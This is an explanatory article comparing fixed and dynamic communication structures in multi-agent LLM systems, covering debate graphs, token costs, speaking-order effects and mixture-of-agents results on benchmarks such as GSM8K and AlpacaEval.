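# Fixed and dynamic communication structures in multi-agent LLM systems: debate, mixture-of-agents and their alternatives

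## Agents, messages and communication graphs

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to text. In a multi-agent LLM system, several copies of a model, or several different models, work on the same question and read some of what the others write. The aim is for one model to catch another's mistakes or supply steps it missed. Researchers have tried such systems on arithmetic, programming, medical diagnosis, fact-checking and the grading of other models' answers. Two designs are common. In multi-agent debate, the models answer, read one another's answers and revise. In mixture-of-agents, layers of models pass drafts forward until a last model writes the answer.

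Debate and mixture-of-agents both need a rule about which model reads whose output. Most designers set that rule once and use it for every question. Others choose the connections to suit the task, or let them change while the models are working, and researchers disagree about whether the extra effort is worthwhile.

### Agents, messages and rounds

An agent is one instance of a language model with its own prompt. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent into four parts: the underlying model, a role such as programmer or checker, a state accumulated from earlier exchanges, and plugins such as web search or a Python interpreter. Two agents may differ in all four parts, or only in the random choice of words as the model generates text. Agents usually share a model, as they did in about four fifths of the debate designs reviewed in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger,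 Oriol and colleagues, 2026).

A message is one agent's output that the system copies into another agent's prompt. A round is one step in which the agents read the messages they are allowed to see and write new answers. In the first round of a debate, the agents normally have no messages to read, so they answer independently.

### The graph, with four agents

Motger and colleagues describe who can read whom with a directed graph, written G = (V, E). The set V contains the agents, and E contains the arrows that connect them. The arrow (u, v) belongs to E when agent u can send its output to agent v. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, also uses an arrow to mean that one agent's output is visible to another. The arrows have a direction because v may read u's output while u never reads v's. A graph of n agents has n(n − 1) possible arrows, and its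 density D is the share of these that it contains.

Take four agents, A, B, C and D, with twelve possible arrows.

| Graph | Arrows | Count | Density | How A's first answer gets to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | every agent to every other | 12 | 1 | directly |
| Ring, one-way | A→B→C→D→A | 4 | 1/3 | through B and C |
| Chain | A→B→C→D | 3 | 1/4 | through B and C; nothing comes back |
| Star, two-way, with B as hub | B↔A, B↔C, B↔D | 6 | 1/2 | through B |
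| Layered | A→C, A→D, B→C, B→D | 4 | 1/3 | directly; nothing comes back |

The ring and the layered graph have the same density but behave differently. In the ring, every agent's answer can eventually influence every other agent, though sometimes only through other agents. In the layered graph, A and B never read anything, so no agent can respond to a mistake they both make until C and D write. In the star, every message passes through B. Motger and colleagues call such a hub a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

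Papers use these names less consistently than the table suggests, so counting a layout's arrows is safer than relying on its name. In the ring in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), each agent reads two fixed neighbours, which with four agents would make eight arrows and a density of 2/3. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) includes a line of agents in which each reads everyone before it, giving six arrows where the plain chain has three. A star whose hub only receives messages is hard to tell from a small mixture-of-agents, in which three models supply drafts and one merges them. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) uses the name "centralized" for a layout of exactly this shape, with three specialists and a summarizer.

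### Unrolling the graph over time

The unrolled graph adds time, which G leaves out. It has one layer per round, each containing a copy of every agent, and every arrow runs from the sender in one round to the receiver in the next.

Four agents over three rounds give twelve points. The full graph has 12 arrows between each pair of neighbouring rounds, or 24 in total, while the one-way ring has 8 in total. An agent usually keeps its own previous answer as well, which adds an arrow from each agent to itself in the next round. The ring no longer contains a loop, because every arrow points forward in time. The graph also shows how far an answer travels. In the ring, A's first answer influences B in round 2, C in round 3 and D only in round 4, so a three-round debate ends before that answer can influence D.

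Zhang and colleagues call these between-round arrows temporal and the arrows inside a single round spatial. B cannot read A's answer until A has finished writing it, so the spatial arrows in a round must not form a loop, and the system has to run each agent after the agents whose answers it reads. With four agents, at most six of the twelve possible arrows can operate inside one round.

The same G can therefore unroll in more than one way. Motger and colleagues illustrate this with ChatEval, in which debaters named Alice, Bob and Carol evaluate texts. The graph is full, with six arrows. In one version, the debaters take turns, and Carol reads what Alice and Bob have just written. In another, they write simultaneously and see only what the others wrote in the previous round. Across the paper's sample, agents take turns in 42.4% of designs and write simultaneously in 47.0%.

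If each round is treated as a layer, a full debate looks much like mixture-of-agents, because every agent reads all the outputs of the previous layer. The difference is that a debate keeps the same agents throughout and asks each to revise its own answer, while mixture-of-agents may use new models in every layer and asks them to merge other models' drafts.

### Token cost

Models process text in tokens, pieces of a few characters each, and providers charge by the token. Wang and colleagues measure the cost of a design as the total number of tokens its agents read and write to answer one question. To estimate this roughly from the unrolled graph, suppose n agents work for T rounds, each answer is m tokens long, and each agent reads k messages per round after the first. The agents then write nTm tokens and read nk(T − 1)m tokens of one another's work, in addition to the question. Over three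 rounds, four agents write 12 answers and read 24 on the full graph, but read only 8 on the one-way ring. The gap widens quickly with the number of agents. In each exchange, ten agents read 90 messages on a full graph and 10 on a one-way ring.

Token use depends on the number of rounds as well as on how the agents are connected. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, eight agents that each read two peers used about 57,400 tokens per question over 14 rounds and about 12,400 over three. Token use therefore grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, as one would expect when agents read only the previous round. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of connecting three agents and found that richer schemes used between 2 and 11.8 times as many tokens as a simple chain.

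Methods that learn their graph also use tokens during learning, before they answer any real questions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* that reports should include these tokens and state how many questions they are spread over.

### Voting without exchange

The cheapest way to use several agents is to let none of them read anything. E is empty and the density is 0. Each agent answers once, and the system takes the most common answer. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, where aᵢ is the answer of agent i, the share of agents behind an answer y is

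p(y) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = y]

and the vote returns the y with the largest share. The bracket counts 1 when agent i gave the answer y and 0 otherwise. If four agents answer 12, 12, 15 and 9, the vote returns 12 with a share of one half. Researchers call this a majority vote even when, as here, no answer has more than half. When the answers are repeated samples from one model, the usual name is self-consistency.

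This vote is the natural baseline for any communication graph. A debate collects more answers than a single model would give, and it also lets agents influence one another. Comparing the debate with a vote among the same number of agents isolates the effect of that influence, while a comparison with a single model mixes the two effects. The vote needs almost no extra computation, because the first round of a debate already produces independent answers that can be counted. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* uses this baseline in a comparison of five arrangements, from no communication to every agent reading every other, which all end with the same vote.

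The literature is inconsistent even about which systems involve communication between agents. In LLM-Debate (2023), each agent receives all the responses from the previous round, and Zhang and colleagues use it as their example of dense communication between rounds. Yet *G-Designer* (2024), which has the same first two authors as their paper, lists LLM-Debate among "non-interactive" designs, and so does *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025). This may be because LLM-Debate's agents exchange nothing within a round.

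### The recurring benchmarks

Six sets of test questions appear in much of the work on communication graphs:

- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics word problems with a numerical answer.
- MATH: problems from mathematics competitions, often in a 500-problem selection called MATH-500.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school level to professional level.
- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, of which the "Diamond" subset is the most carefully vetted.
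- HumanEval: short Python functions to write from a description, with tests that check whether they run correctly.
- AlpacaEval: open-ended instructions, where a model acting as judge compares each response with a reference response.

A simple vote works on the first four benchmarks because agents can give identical answers. Two programs or two essays rarely match word for word, so HumanEval and AlpacaEval require a judge, a test or a model that merges drafts. With the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna, every scheme that Wang and colleagues tried on GSM8K scored between 97.3% and 99.3%, which leaves little room for one graph to beat another.

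### What "dynamic" means

Papers that reject fixed graphs tend to call their own graph dynamic or adaptive. The words cover at least four procedures:

- Choosing a graph per task. The method tries out connections on sample questions, say from MMLU, and keeps one graph for the whole benchmark.
- Choosing a graph per question. A trained generator takes in the question and produces a graph, which then stays in place until the agents finish. G-Designer works like this, and so does *Codebook Agent* (2026).
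- Redrawing the graph at random each round. Wang and colleagues let every agent draw two peers afresh in each round, whatever anyone has answered.
- Redrawing the graph each round in response to the agents. In the system of Lu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DyTopo*, agents describe what they need and what they can offer, and the system connects those whose descriptions match. *PEAR* (2026) re-routes messages according to the confidence that agents report.

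A static topology is a communication graph that the designer sets and keeps the same for every question and every round. A per-task topology is chosen for a task or a single question before the agents start, then kept. A run-time topology changes between rounds, either at random or in response to what agents have said. A graph chosen per question can suit a hard question, but it can't be changed in response to an error an agent makes in round 2. Random redrawing doesn't respond to errors either, though it exposes each agent to more of its peers over time.

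The literature uses the labels "static" and "dynamic" inconsistently, as its treatment of AgentPrune shows. This method, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Cut the Crap*, learns a weight for each connection in the communication graph and deletes the weak connections once. According to Liu and colleagues, the deletion happens either after the early rounds of one question or after training on a subset of questions, with the resulting graph reused for the rest. Motger and colleagues classify the method as static because the connections stay constant while the agents reason. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, likewise place it offline, before deployment. But *Graph-GRPO* (2026) lists it among adaptive topologies, and *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026) puts graph pruning under "dynamic topology learning". *Roles with Rails* (2026) gives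 AgentPrune a full tick for adapting its graph and gives a lower mark to DyLAN, which deactivates agents in the middle of a problem, whereas Motger and colleagues treat DyLAN as the more dynamic of the two.

Each of these labels is defensible because some authors call a graph dynamic if it differs between tasks, and others if it changes during a single question. AgentPrune meets the first criterion but usually not the second. G-Designer is also classified inconsistently. Yue and colleagues count it as dynamic because each question gets its own graph, while *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) treats it as static graph synthesis. *Dynamic Generation of Multi-LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) uses "dynamic" in its title but leaves graphs that vary over time to future work.

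Some systems are hard to classify as fixed or dynamic. According to Liu and colleagues, AgentDropout, a relative of AgentPrune, samples the schedule for all rounds before the agents begin, so its graph changes from round to round but nothing an agent writes can alter it. Tillmann uses "dynamic" partly for changes in group membership, as in systems that add or remove agents on demand or retire an agent once it has given the same answer twice. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, the "dynamic" layout picks roles from a pool of five according to context.

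Yue and colleagues propose replacing the single label "static" or "dynamic" with two labels. The first records whether the structure is decided offline, just before a run, or during it. The second records what can vary at that point: nothing, a selection from a larger graph, a newly generated graph, or edits to a running one. A rule written in advance, such as "if retrieval fails, retry once", still counts as static under this scheme, even though it makes runs differ. The scheme is clumsier than "static" and "dynamic", but papers that use it will mean the same thing by their terms.

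### How common fixed graphs are

The best count of what designers use comes from the review by Motger and colleagues. In March 2025 they ran a deliberately narrow search of Scopus, a database of academic publications, which returned 29 papers, 11 of which met their criteria. They then added 12 papers that those 11 cite and, in July 2025, another 118 that cite the collection. At least two reviewers assessed nearly every candidate, apart from 367 that a single author had removed as plainly irrelevant. The final set holds 141 papers, but some test several designs, so the percentages refer to 151 approaches.

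Of these approaches, 134 (88.7%) are static and 15 (9.9%) are dynamic. The graph is fully connected in 72.2% of them. Another 23.2% use a structured network such as a chain, star or tree, and 3.3% divide the agents into groups.

The figure for static designs includes per-task topologies such as AgentPrune's, because Motger and colleagues call a design dynamic only if its arrows change during the debate. It also includes debates between two agents, which count as both static and full, though two agents leave hardly any other choice of structure. The review covers discussions over several rounds and excludes one-way feedback and pipelines that only pass on finished subtasks, so its percentages describe debate rather than multi-agent systems in general. It covers work up to July 2025, before DyTopo, PEAR and the random routing of Wang and colleagues appeared.

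Even with those allowances, static, full graphs still predominate. Motger and colleagues write that the field settled on them "by convention rather than systematic comparison". Only a few of the papers compare graphs under the same conditions, and those few report that sparser graphs can match the full one at lower cost. The full graph's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it works best.

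## The case for fixed debate in which every agent reads every other

The full graph has experimental support as well as convention behind it. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), copies of ChatGPT read all of one another's answers and revised their own, and the debates beat a majority vote on two mathematics tests. Later papers often call this system LLM-Debate. Its defenders can add that the design needs no training, and that it is less rigid than it looks because agents can give different weight to different messages.

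### The procedure, step by step

1. The system sends the question to each agent separately. The agents normally share one model and one prompt, so only chance makes their answers differ.
2. For each agent, the system pastes the answers of all the other agents into a new prompt and asks for an updated answer. In school mathematics, the prompt introduces them as "the solutions to the problem from other agents", offers them as additional information and repeats the question.
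3. The system repeats the second step with the new answers, for a number of rounds set in advance. By the end the agents nearly always agree.

Du and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One agent gets this in the first round. The other subtracts the 35 in the wrong place, can't determine the number of rubies, guesses 40 and answers 225. A vote at this point would have been a tie. After reading the correct solution, the second agent accepts that there are 140 rubies but still subtracts 35 from the emeralds, which gives 560. It doesn't reach 595 until the third round.

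Debate can also produce an answer that no agent started with. In another of their examples, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. Her computer restarts 40% of the way through, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. ChatGPT first answered that the download would take 120 minutes, and Google's chatbot Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT gave the correct answer of 160 minutes (40 + 20 + 100), which a vote on the first answers could not have produced.

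The appendix also includes a case in which debate failed, on a question about a factory worker's output. The correct answer is 18 toys per hour. Two agents began with 22 and 2, and one of them reached 18 in the second round. In the third round both settled on 3.6, even though both could read the correct answer.

### The 2023 results

Du and colleagues used three agents and two rounds for their main comparison, with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. In the worked examples, the agents answer independently in round 1, so two rounds would mean a single revision. The arithmetic questions were expressions with six numbers, such as 12+15×21+0−3×27.

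| Method | Arithmetic (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 77.0 ± 4.2 |
| One agent, criticising its own answer | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 75.0 ± 4.3 |
| Majority vote | 69.0 ± 4.6 | 81.0 ± 3.9 |
| Debate | 81.8 ± 2.3 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |

Each test had 100 questions. The margins for the vote match one standard error, which for a score of 81% is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 100), or 3.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between debate and voting on GSM8K is then about √(3.9² + 3.5²) = 5.2 points, which is more than the 4-point gap. On arithmetic, the gap of 12.8 points is about two and a half standard errors. This calculation ignores that both methods answered the same questions, and accounting for that would probably shrink the standard errors a little. The arithmetic result is fairly solid, but the GSM8K result could be luck.

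The comparison also favours debate because three agents produce six answers over two rounds of debate but only three for a vote. Some researchers argue that voting explains most of debate's gains. Du and colleagues report improvements over a single agent on MMLU, from 63.9% to 71.1%, and on the accuracy of short biographies of computer scientists, from 66.0% to 73.8%. They left voting out of these tests because individual responses are hard to compare. This is a weak reason for MMLU, which is multiple-choice, though a good one for biographies.

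Recent models get nearly every GSM8K question right, so these 2023 scores are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain from debate.

The finding about prompts may have held up better. Du and colleagues compared a prompt that asked agents to update their answers based on the other agents' opinions with one that asked them to treat those opinions as "additional advice". With the second wording, agents kept their own solutions for longer, took more rounds to agree and ended with better answers. Agents were otherwise rather agreeable, which Du and colleagues suggest may come from training models to follow instructions and please human raters. The wording changed how readily agents gave way to what they read, while the communication graph stayed the same.

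### What reading everything costs

In a full graph of n agents, each agent reads n − 1 answers in every revision round, so the group reads n(n − 1). Three agents read 6 answers, six read 30 and twelve read 132. Doubling the number of agents doubles the number of answers written but more than quadruples the number read.

The formula applies when agents see only the previous round. In some debates, agents instead take turns and keep the whole discussion in the prompt. The agent writing the tenth message then reads all nine earlier ones, including its own. Over T rounds, n agents read a total of nT(nT − 1)/2 messages. Three agents debating for four rounds would read 66 messages instead of 18.

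Besides costing more, long prompts can exceed the amount of text a model can take in. Du and colleagues reached ChatGPT's limit with larger groups, so they had the model summarise the other agents' answers first, which also improved accuracy. Summaries give each debater less to read, but the summarising model still has to read the original answers.

Evidence on whether larger groups perform better is mixed. In the arithmetic test, accuracy rose with the number of agents, and also with the number of rounds up to about four. But in translation, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) found in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* that human ratings on a five-point scale fell from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.49 with four. In a sample of debates they read, debaters in bigger groups tended to forget what others had argued. Both experiments used models from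 2023, and newer ones handle long text much better.

### Why designers keep the full graph

First, fixed debate needs no preparation. Du and colleagues used one procedure for six tasks and needed only the model's text output, so the method works with any commercial model. A learned graph requires sample questions and a training run, and it may not suit a new task.

Motger and colleagues give two more reasons for keeping connections fixed. A designer can estimate token use in advance, since the number of messages doesn't depend on what agents write. Experiments are also easier to interpret, because if accuracy changes when a researcher changes the prompts or models, the connections can't be the cause.

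These three reasons support any fixed graph, including a ring, where each agent reads far fewer messages. The argument for connecting every agent to every other is that no useful message gets cut off. Suppose one of six agents finds the right answer. In a full graph, the other five can all read it in the next round, while in a one-way ring only one can. Motger and colleagues warn that designers of sparse graphs must avoid removing critical flows of information, and a full graph avoids this risk because it keeps every connection. However, it also spreads a persuasive wrong answer to every agent just as quickly.

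### What agents see and what they heed

A fixed graph determines only what an agent sees. How far the agent heeds each message can still vary from one question to the next. If a peer is reliable on chemistry but unreliable on law, the others can read it equally often on both and still heed it less on law. This is the best reply to critics who object that the same connections can't suit every question.

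A model from sociology, the Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990, makes this distinction precise. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, apply it to language models. Each agent i has a belief bᵢ, a list of probabilities over the possible answers, which starts at sᵢ and changes each round:

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

The number γᵢ is the agent's stubbornness, meaning its attachment to its first belief. The number αᵢ is the weight it puts on its current belief rather than on other agents' beliefs. The weights wᵢⱼ divide the remaining attention among the other agents and add up to 1. A weight must be zero if its arrow is missing and can take any value otherwise.

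Suppose an agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2. It reads two other agents, which give that answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. On the same graph, its own probability rises to about 0.42 if it weights them 0.8 and 0.2, but only to about 0.22 if those weights are swapped.

Bause and colleagues tested whether weights shift. They ran five agents on a full graph for five rounds, using GPT-5.4 Mini and two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBQ (which tests for social bias) and CommonsenseQA. Each agent gave an answer and a probability for each option. The researchers then fitted the weights to each discussion and found that they varied a great deal between questions.

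Variation alone is weak evidence, because with five agents the model has 25 adjustable numbers per question, and some of the variation could be noise from the fitting. Influence was also predictable, which is better evidence. Given measurements such as each agent's initial confidence, agreement with the group and accuracy, a statistical model identified the most influential agent about 90% of the time. Du and colleagues had similarly noticed that agents changed their answers easily on facts about which ChatGPT was unsure, and were hard to persuade where separate copies already agreed.

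So agents on a fixed graph probably do shift their attention, but not necessarily towards the right agent. Bause and colleagues found that an agent's influence depended mainly on its confidence, especially relative to the rest of the group, and on its stubbornness, and less on whether it was right. Prompts that told an agent to act as a doctor or a careless student also changed its influence.

Following the most confident agent helps when more confident agents are more often right. Suppose that one of five agents gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, while the other four each give it 0.2 and give the same wrong answer 0.5. Averaging all five puts the wrong answer ahead, at about 0.41 to 0.34, but following the most confident agent gets the question right. If the confident agent were the mistaken one and the other four favoured the right answer, following it would replace a correct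 average with a wrong answer.

Bause and colleagues compared debate with two ways of combining the first beliefs without any discussion. One was a plain average. The other used fixed weights that they had tuned for accuracy across all the questions, which gives it an advantage that a real system wouldn't have. With three models and four styles of prompt, there are twelve comparisons per benchmark. Counting from their accuracy figures gives:

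| Benchmark | Debate more accurate than plain average | Debate more accurate than tuned fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| BBQ | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

On MMLU-Pro, debate beat the plain average in all twelve comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. Many of these differences are smaller than their error margins, but an advantage in all twelve is unlikely to be chance. The CommonsenseQA results show no sign that discussion helped. The defense of fixed debate against the charge of rigidity therefore holds on one benchmark out of three, at least if the aim is better answers.

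It has two further gaps. First, all the experiments used a full graph, so they can't show whether agents direct their attention better than a system that chose the connections for them. Bause and colleagues leave open how much routing could improve the results. Second, ignoring a message saves no computation, because the agent has to read it first. The agents still process n(n − 1) messages per round even if they all end up following one agent.

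The Friedkin–Johnsen model also doesn't account for what happened with Carla's download. Its final beliefs are weighted averages of the initial ones, so no answer can end up with a higher probability than the highest any agent gave it at the start. The model covers agents persuading one another, but not an agent that reads a flawed solution and works out something new.

### Judges and speaking orders

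Many fixed debates add a judge. Motger and colleagues found that a judge or similar agent makes the final decision in 39.1% of designs. In the system of Liang and colleagues, one debater argues for an answer, a second argues against it, and the judge reads both. After each round, the judge either declares a solution or lets the debate continue, up to three rounds. The length of the debate can therefore vary even though the connections are fixed, so an easy question takes less computation than a hard one. Most debates ended after one round, and forcing them to continue made the translations worse.

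On 200 arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with this debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% without debate, so switching to the better model raised accuracy more than adding debate did. Some disagreement between the debaters helped, but they did worse when told to disagree on every point than when given a milder instruction.

A judge may favour debaters that use its own model. When GPT-4 judged a debate between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it chose GPT-4's side by 136 to 52 when GPT-4 spoke second and by 120 to 77 when GPT-4 spoke first. Liang and colleagues interpret this as bias, but GPT-4 was also the stronger debater, so the judge may have chosen its side because its answers were better.

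In other designs, agents speak in a set order and each reads everything said so far, so only the first speaker answers independently. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) measured the effect of speaking order in four-round debates between one strong model and two copies of a weaker one, using ten pairs of models and four multiple-choice benchmarks. On questions where the two models would have answered differently on their own and the debate settled on one of their answers, it settled on the strong model's 79.84% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.78% with the strong model first and 66.43% with it last, compared with 62.32% for the strong model alone.

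Xu and colleagues then tried to repair the worse order with personality prompts. Telling the strong model to be less agreeable raised accuracy by 1.64 points, while telling the weak models to be less agreeable lowered it by 2.42. This qualifies the earlier finding on stubborn prompts, which came from groups of identical agents. In a mixed group, stubbornness helps only if the strong model has it. Making the weak models more agreeable as well gave the strong model still more influence, but accuracy was almost a point lower than when only the strong model's prompt was changed.

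The effect of speaking order can also fade during a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. Attitudes moved towards whichever partisan spoke first, mostly in the early rounds. By the closing remarks, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

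Simultaneous debate has no first speaker, but the system still has to paste the answers into the prompt in some order. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, varied that order in full-graph debates with ten agents and one revision. Placing the correct answers last raised accuracy on logic puzzles from 87.2% to 90.4% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 41.2% to 64.0% with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. No one can use this ordering in practice, since it requires knowing which answers are correct, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried putting the answer with the most agreement last. That raised accuracy from the same starting scores to 89.2% and 50.0%.

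Early speakers win in one of the two results, and late answers win in the other. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the messages are produced. In simultaneous debate, the agents have already written their answers, so the order affects only how much attention the reader gives each one. When agents take turns, the first message shapes what later speakers write, so little disagreement may remain by the end of the round.

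In both cases, message order changed the result even though every agent could still read every other. Motger and colleagues note that studies of turn-taking debates rarely control for this order. A comparison between two graphs could therefore attribute a difference to the connections when message order caused it.

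## The case for fixed layers: mixture-of-agents

Mixture-of-agents passes drafts forward through layers of models. The agents read as much as they would in a full debate, but none has an answer of its own to revise. Wang, Wang and colleagues built the design for open-ended requests, which have no short answer to vote on. They first released it in June 2024 and describe it in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2025). Like fixed debate, it needs no training and works with any model that accepts a prompt.

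### Drafting and merging

A proposer supplies a draft for other models to use, and an aggregator merges several drafts into one. Models in the middle layers do both jobs, since their merged text becomes a draft for the next layer. For a system with n models in layer i, the rule is

yᵢ = ⊕ⱼ [Aᵢ,ⱼ(xᵢ)] + x₁,  xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ

Here Aᵢ,ⱼ is the j-th model in layer i, xᵢ is the text it receives, and x₁ is the user's original question. The symbol ⊕ means that all n outputs are placed inside a merging prompt, and the plus sign means that text is joined. Every model in the next layer therefore receives the same input: the merging instructions, the n outputs and the question. The last layer needs only one model, and its output is the reply.

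The merging prompt includes instructions to write "a single, high-quality response" and not simply copy the drafts, along with a warning that some of them may be biased or wrong. The drafts follow as a numbered list. In the code in *Together mixture of agents (MoA)*, a guide from Together AI, the company behind the design, the list has no model names, so a model in the second layer may read its own earlier draft with nothing in the prompt to identify it.

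The equation passes on drafts only from the layer just finished. If a first-layer draft contains a good idea and every model in the second layer leaves it out, the final writer never receives it. *VeriMoA* (2025), which adapts the design to writing code for computer hardware, calls this a critical weakness and attributes it to invented content and poor merging. *RMoA* (2025) also lists information loss among the design's limits.

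### Thirteen calls and forty-two drafts

The default system uses six open-weight models: Qwen1.5-110B, Qwen1.5-72B, WizardLM-2 8x22B, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral 8x22B and dbrx-instruct. It has three layers. All six models generate responses in each of the first two, and Qwen1.5-110B alone generates the response in the third.

| Layer | Models writing | Drafts each model reads | Drafts read in the layer |
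|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | | 42 |

With n models in every layer but the last, l layers take n(l − 1) + 1 calls and involve reading n²(l − 2) + n drafts. For six models, two layers take 7 calls and involve reading 6 drafts, while three layers take 13 calls and involve reading 42, so the middle layer accounts for most of the reading. In one comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues, adding a second merging step raised the cost per request from about 0.9 cents to about 3.2 cents and the score from 61.3% to 65.7%.

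Other researchers count layers differently. *Graph-of-Agents* (Yun, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 19 calls for its own run of mixture-of-agents with six models, which fits three full layers followed by an aggregator. The models in that version would read 78 drafts in total. Together AI's code supports the smaller count of 13 calls, because its three-layer setting runs the six proposers twice and then calls the aggregator once. The choice of count affects how much a rival method appears to save. The method in *Graph-of-Agents* needs 11 calls, which is 8 fewer than 19 but only 2 fewer than 13.

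The models within a layer can run at the same time, but each layer must wait for the previous one, so the user sees nothing until the last model starts writing. Together AI acknowledged this delay in its original announcement, *Together MoA* (2024). A year later it named the amount of computation and the complexity of the design as the two obstacles to using it in practice. To avoid both, it trained one small model on the outputs of the whole system. *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source Models* (Wang et al.) reports that this raised Llama-3.1-8B from 22.3% to 57.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The small model answers alone, so the layers are needed only to produce its training data.

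### The results of 2024

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one from an earlier GPT-4, and the score corrects for length. The default mixture-of-agents system scored 65.1%, against 57.5% for GPT-4o, the previous leader. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, the same system scored 77.4%, slightly below GPT-4o's 79.2%. Much stronger models have since replaced all the models used, so these results are now of historical interest.

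A cheaper version with two layers scored 59.3% on AlpacaEval, above GPT-4o but 5.8 points below the default system. It had one layer fewer and a weaker model, Qwen1.5-72B, writing the final answer. A two-layer version ending in Qwen1.5-110B scored 61.3%, so removing the third layer accounts for about 3.8 points of the drop and the weaker final model for about 2.

Model judges may favor thorough replies even after a correction for length, and the merging prompt includes an explicit instruction to be comprehensive. On tests with definite answers, which provide a useful check, the two-layer system also beat the best single model, by 82.7% to 79.9% on MMLU and by 57.0% to 54.4% on MATH. However, Wang, Wang and colleagues didn't compare these scores with a majority vote among the same six models, so the gains may not come from the merging at all.

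### Do weaker drafts help?

The design rests on what Wang, Wang and colleagues call the "collaborativeness" of language models, the claim that a model writes better when it can see other models' answers, even if those models are weaker than it is. The table gives AlpacaEval scores from their paper. In the third column, each model merges drafts from all six models. In the fourth, each model writes six drafts by itself, and Qwen1.5-110B merges them. The paper's results table has no score for dbrx-instruct alone.

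| Model | Alone (%) | As aggregator (%) | As sole proposer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9 | 61.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6 | 59.3 | 53.3 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 51.3 | 52.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 34.4 | 45.0 | 60.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| dbrx-instruct | – | 41.5 | 55.1 |

All five models that were also scored alone did better after reading drafts, though WizardLM gained only 1.6 points. WizardLM scored highest alone and was the most useful proposer, but both Qwen models were better aggregators. Wang, Wang and colleagues single out WizardLM as a good proposer and poor aggregator. Llama-3 has much the same problem on these figures, ranking second as a proposer and fifth as an aggregator, although they call it versatile. The choice of aggregator affected scores more than the choice of proposer, with a range of about 20 points compared with about 10.

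Drafts from a weaker model raised Qwen1.5-110B's score from 43.9% alone to 54.8%. It read six drafts from Mixtral, which scored 13 points lower than Qwen1.5-110B on its own. But Qwen1.5-110B reached 56.7% after reading six of its own drafts, so most of the improvement seems to come from having several drafts to work from, whoever wrote them. Llama-3 is the best evidence that a weaker model's drafts can help more than a model's own. It was weaker than Qwen1.5-110B, but Qwen1.5-110B scored higher after reading Llama-3's drafts than after reading its own.

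The case for mixing different models is weaker. Six different proposers scored 61.3%, against 56.7% for Qwen1.5-110B sampled six times, and Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that variety helps. But WizardLM sampled six times scored 63.8%, more than the mixture. The mixture may have beaten Qwen1.5-110B partly because it included WizardLM and Llama-3. A later variant, Self-MoA, samples one strong model repeatedly instead of mixing models.

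To test whether an aggregator does more than copy the best draft, Wang, Wang and colleagues had Qwen1.5-110B choose one of the six drafts and return it unchanged. This scored well below merging. They also give two examples. For a question about how to become an author, the judge gave the drafts at most a 0.16 chance of beating the reference, and the merged reply 0.33. For a question about the song "Smooth", one draft included its twelve weeks at the top of the American chart and another included the fact that it was a collaboration with Santana. The merged reply contained both facts and got 0.99, the same as the best draft. Two chosen examples are weak evidence, but they show that an aggregator can combine facts from different drafts, which a vote can't do.

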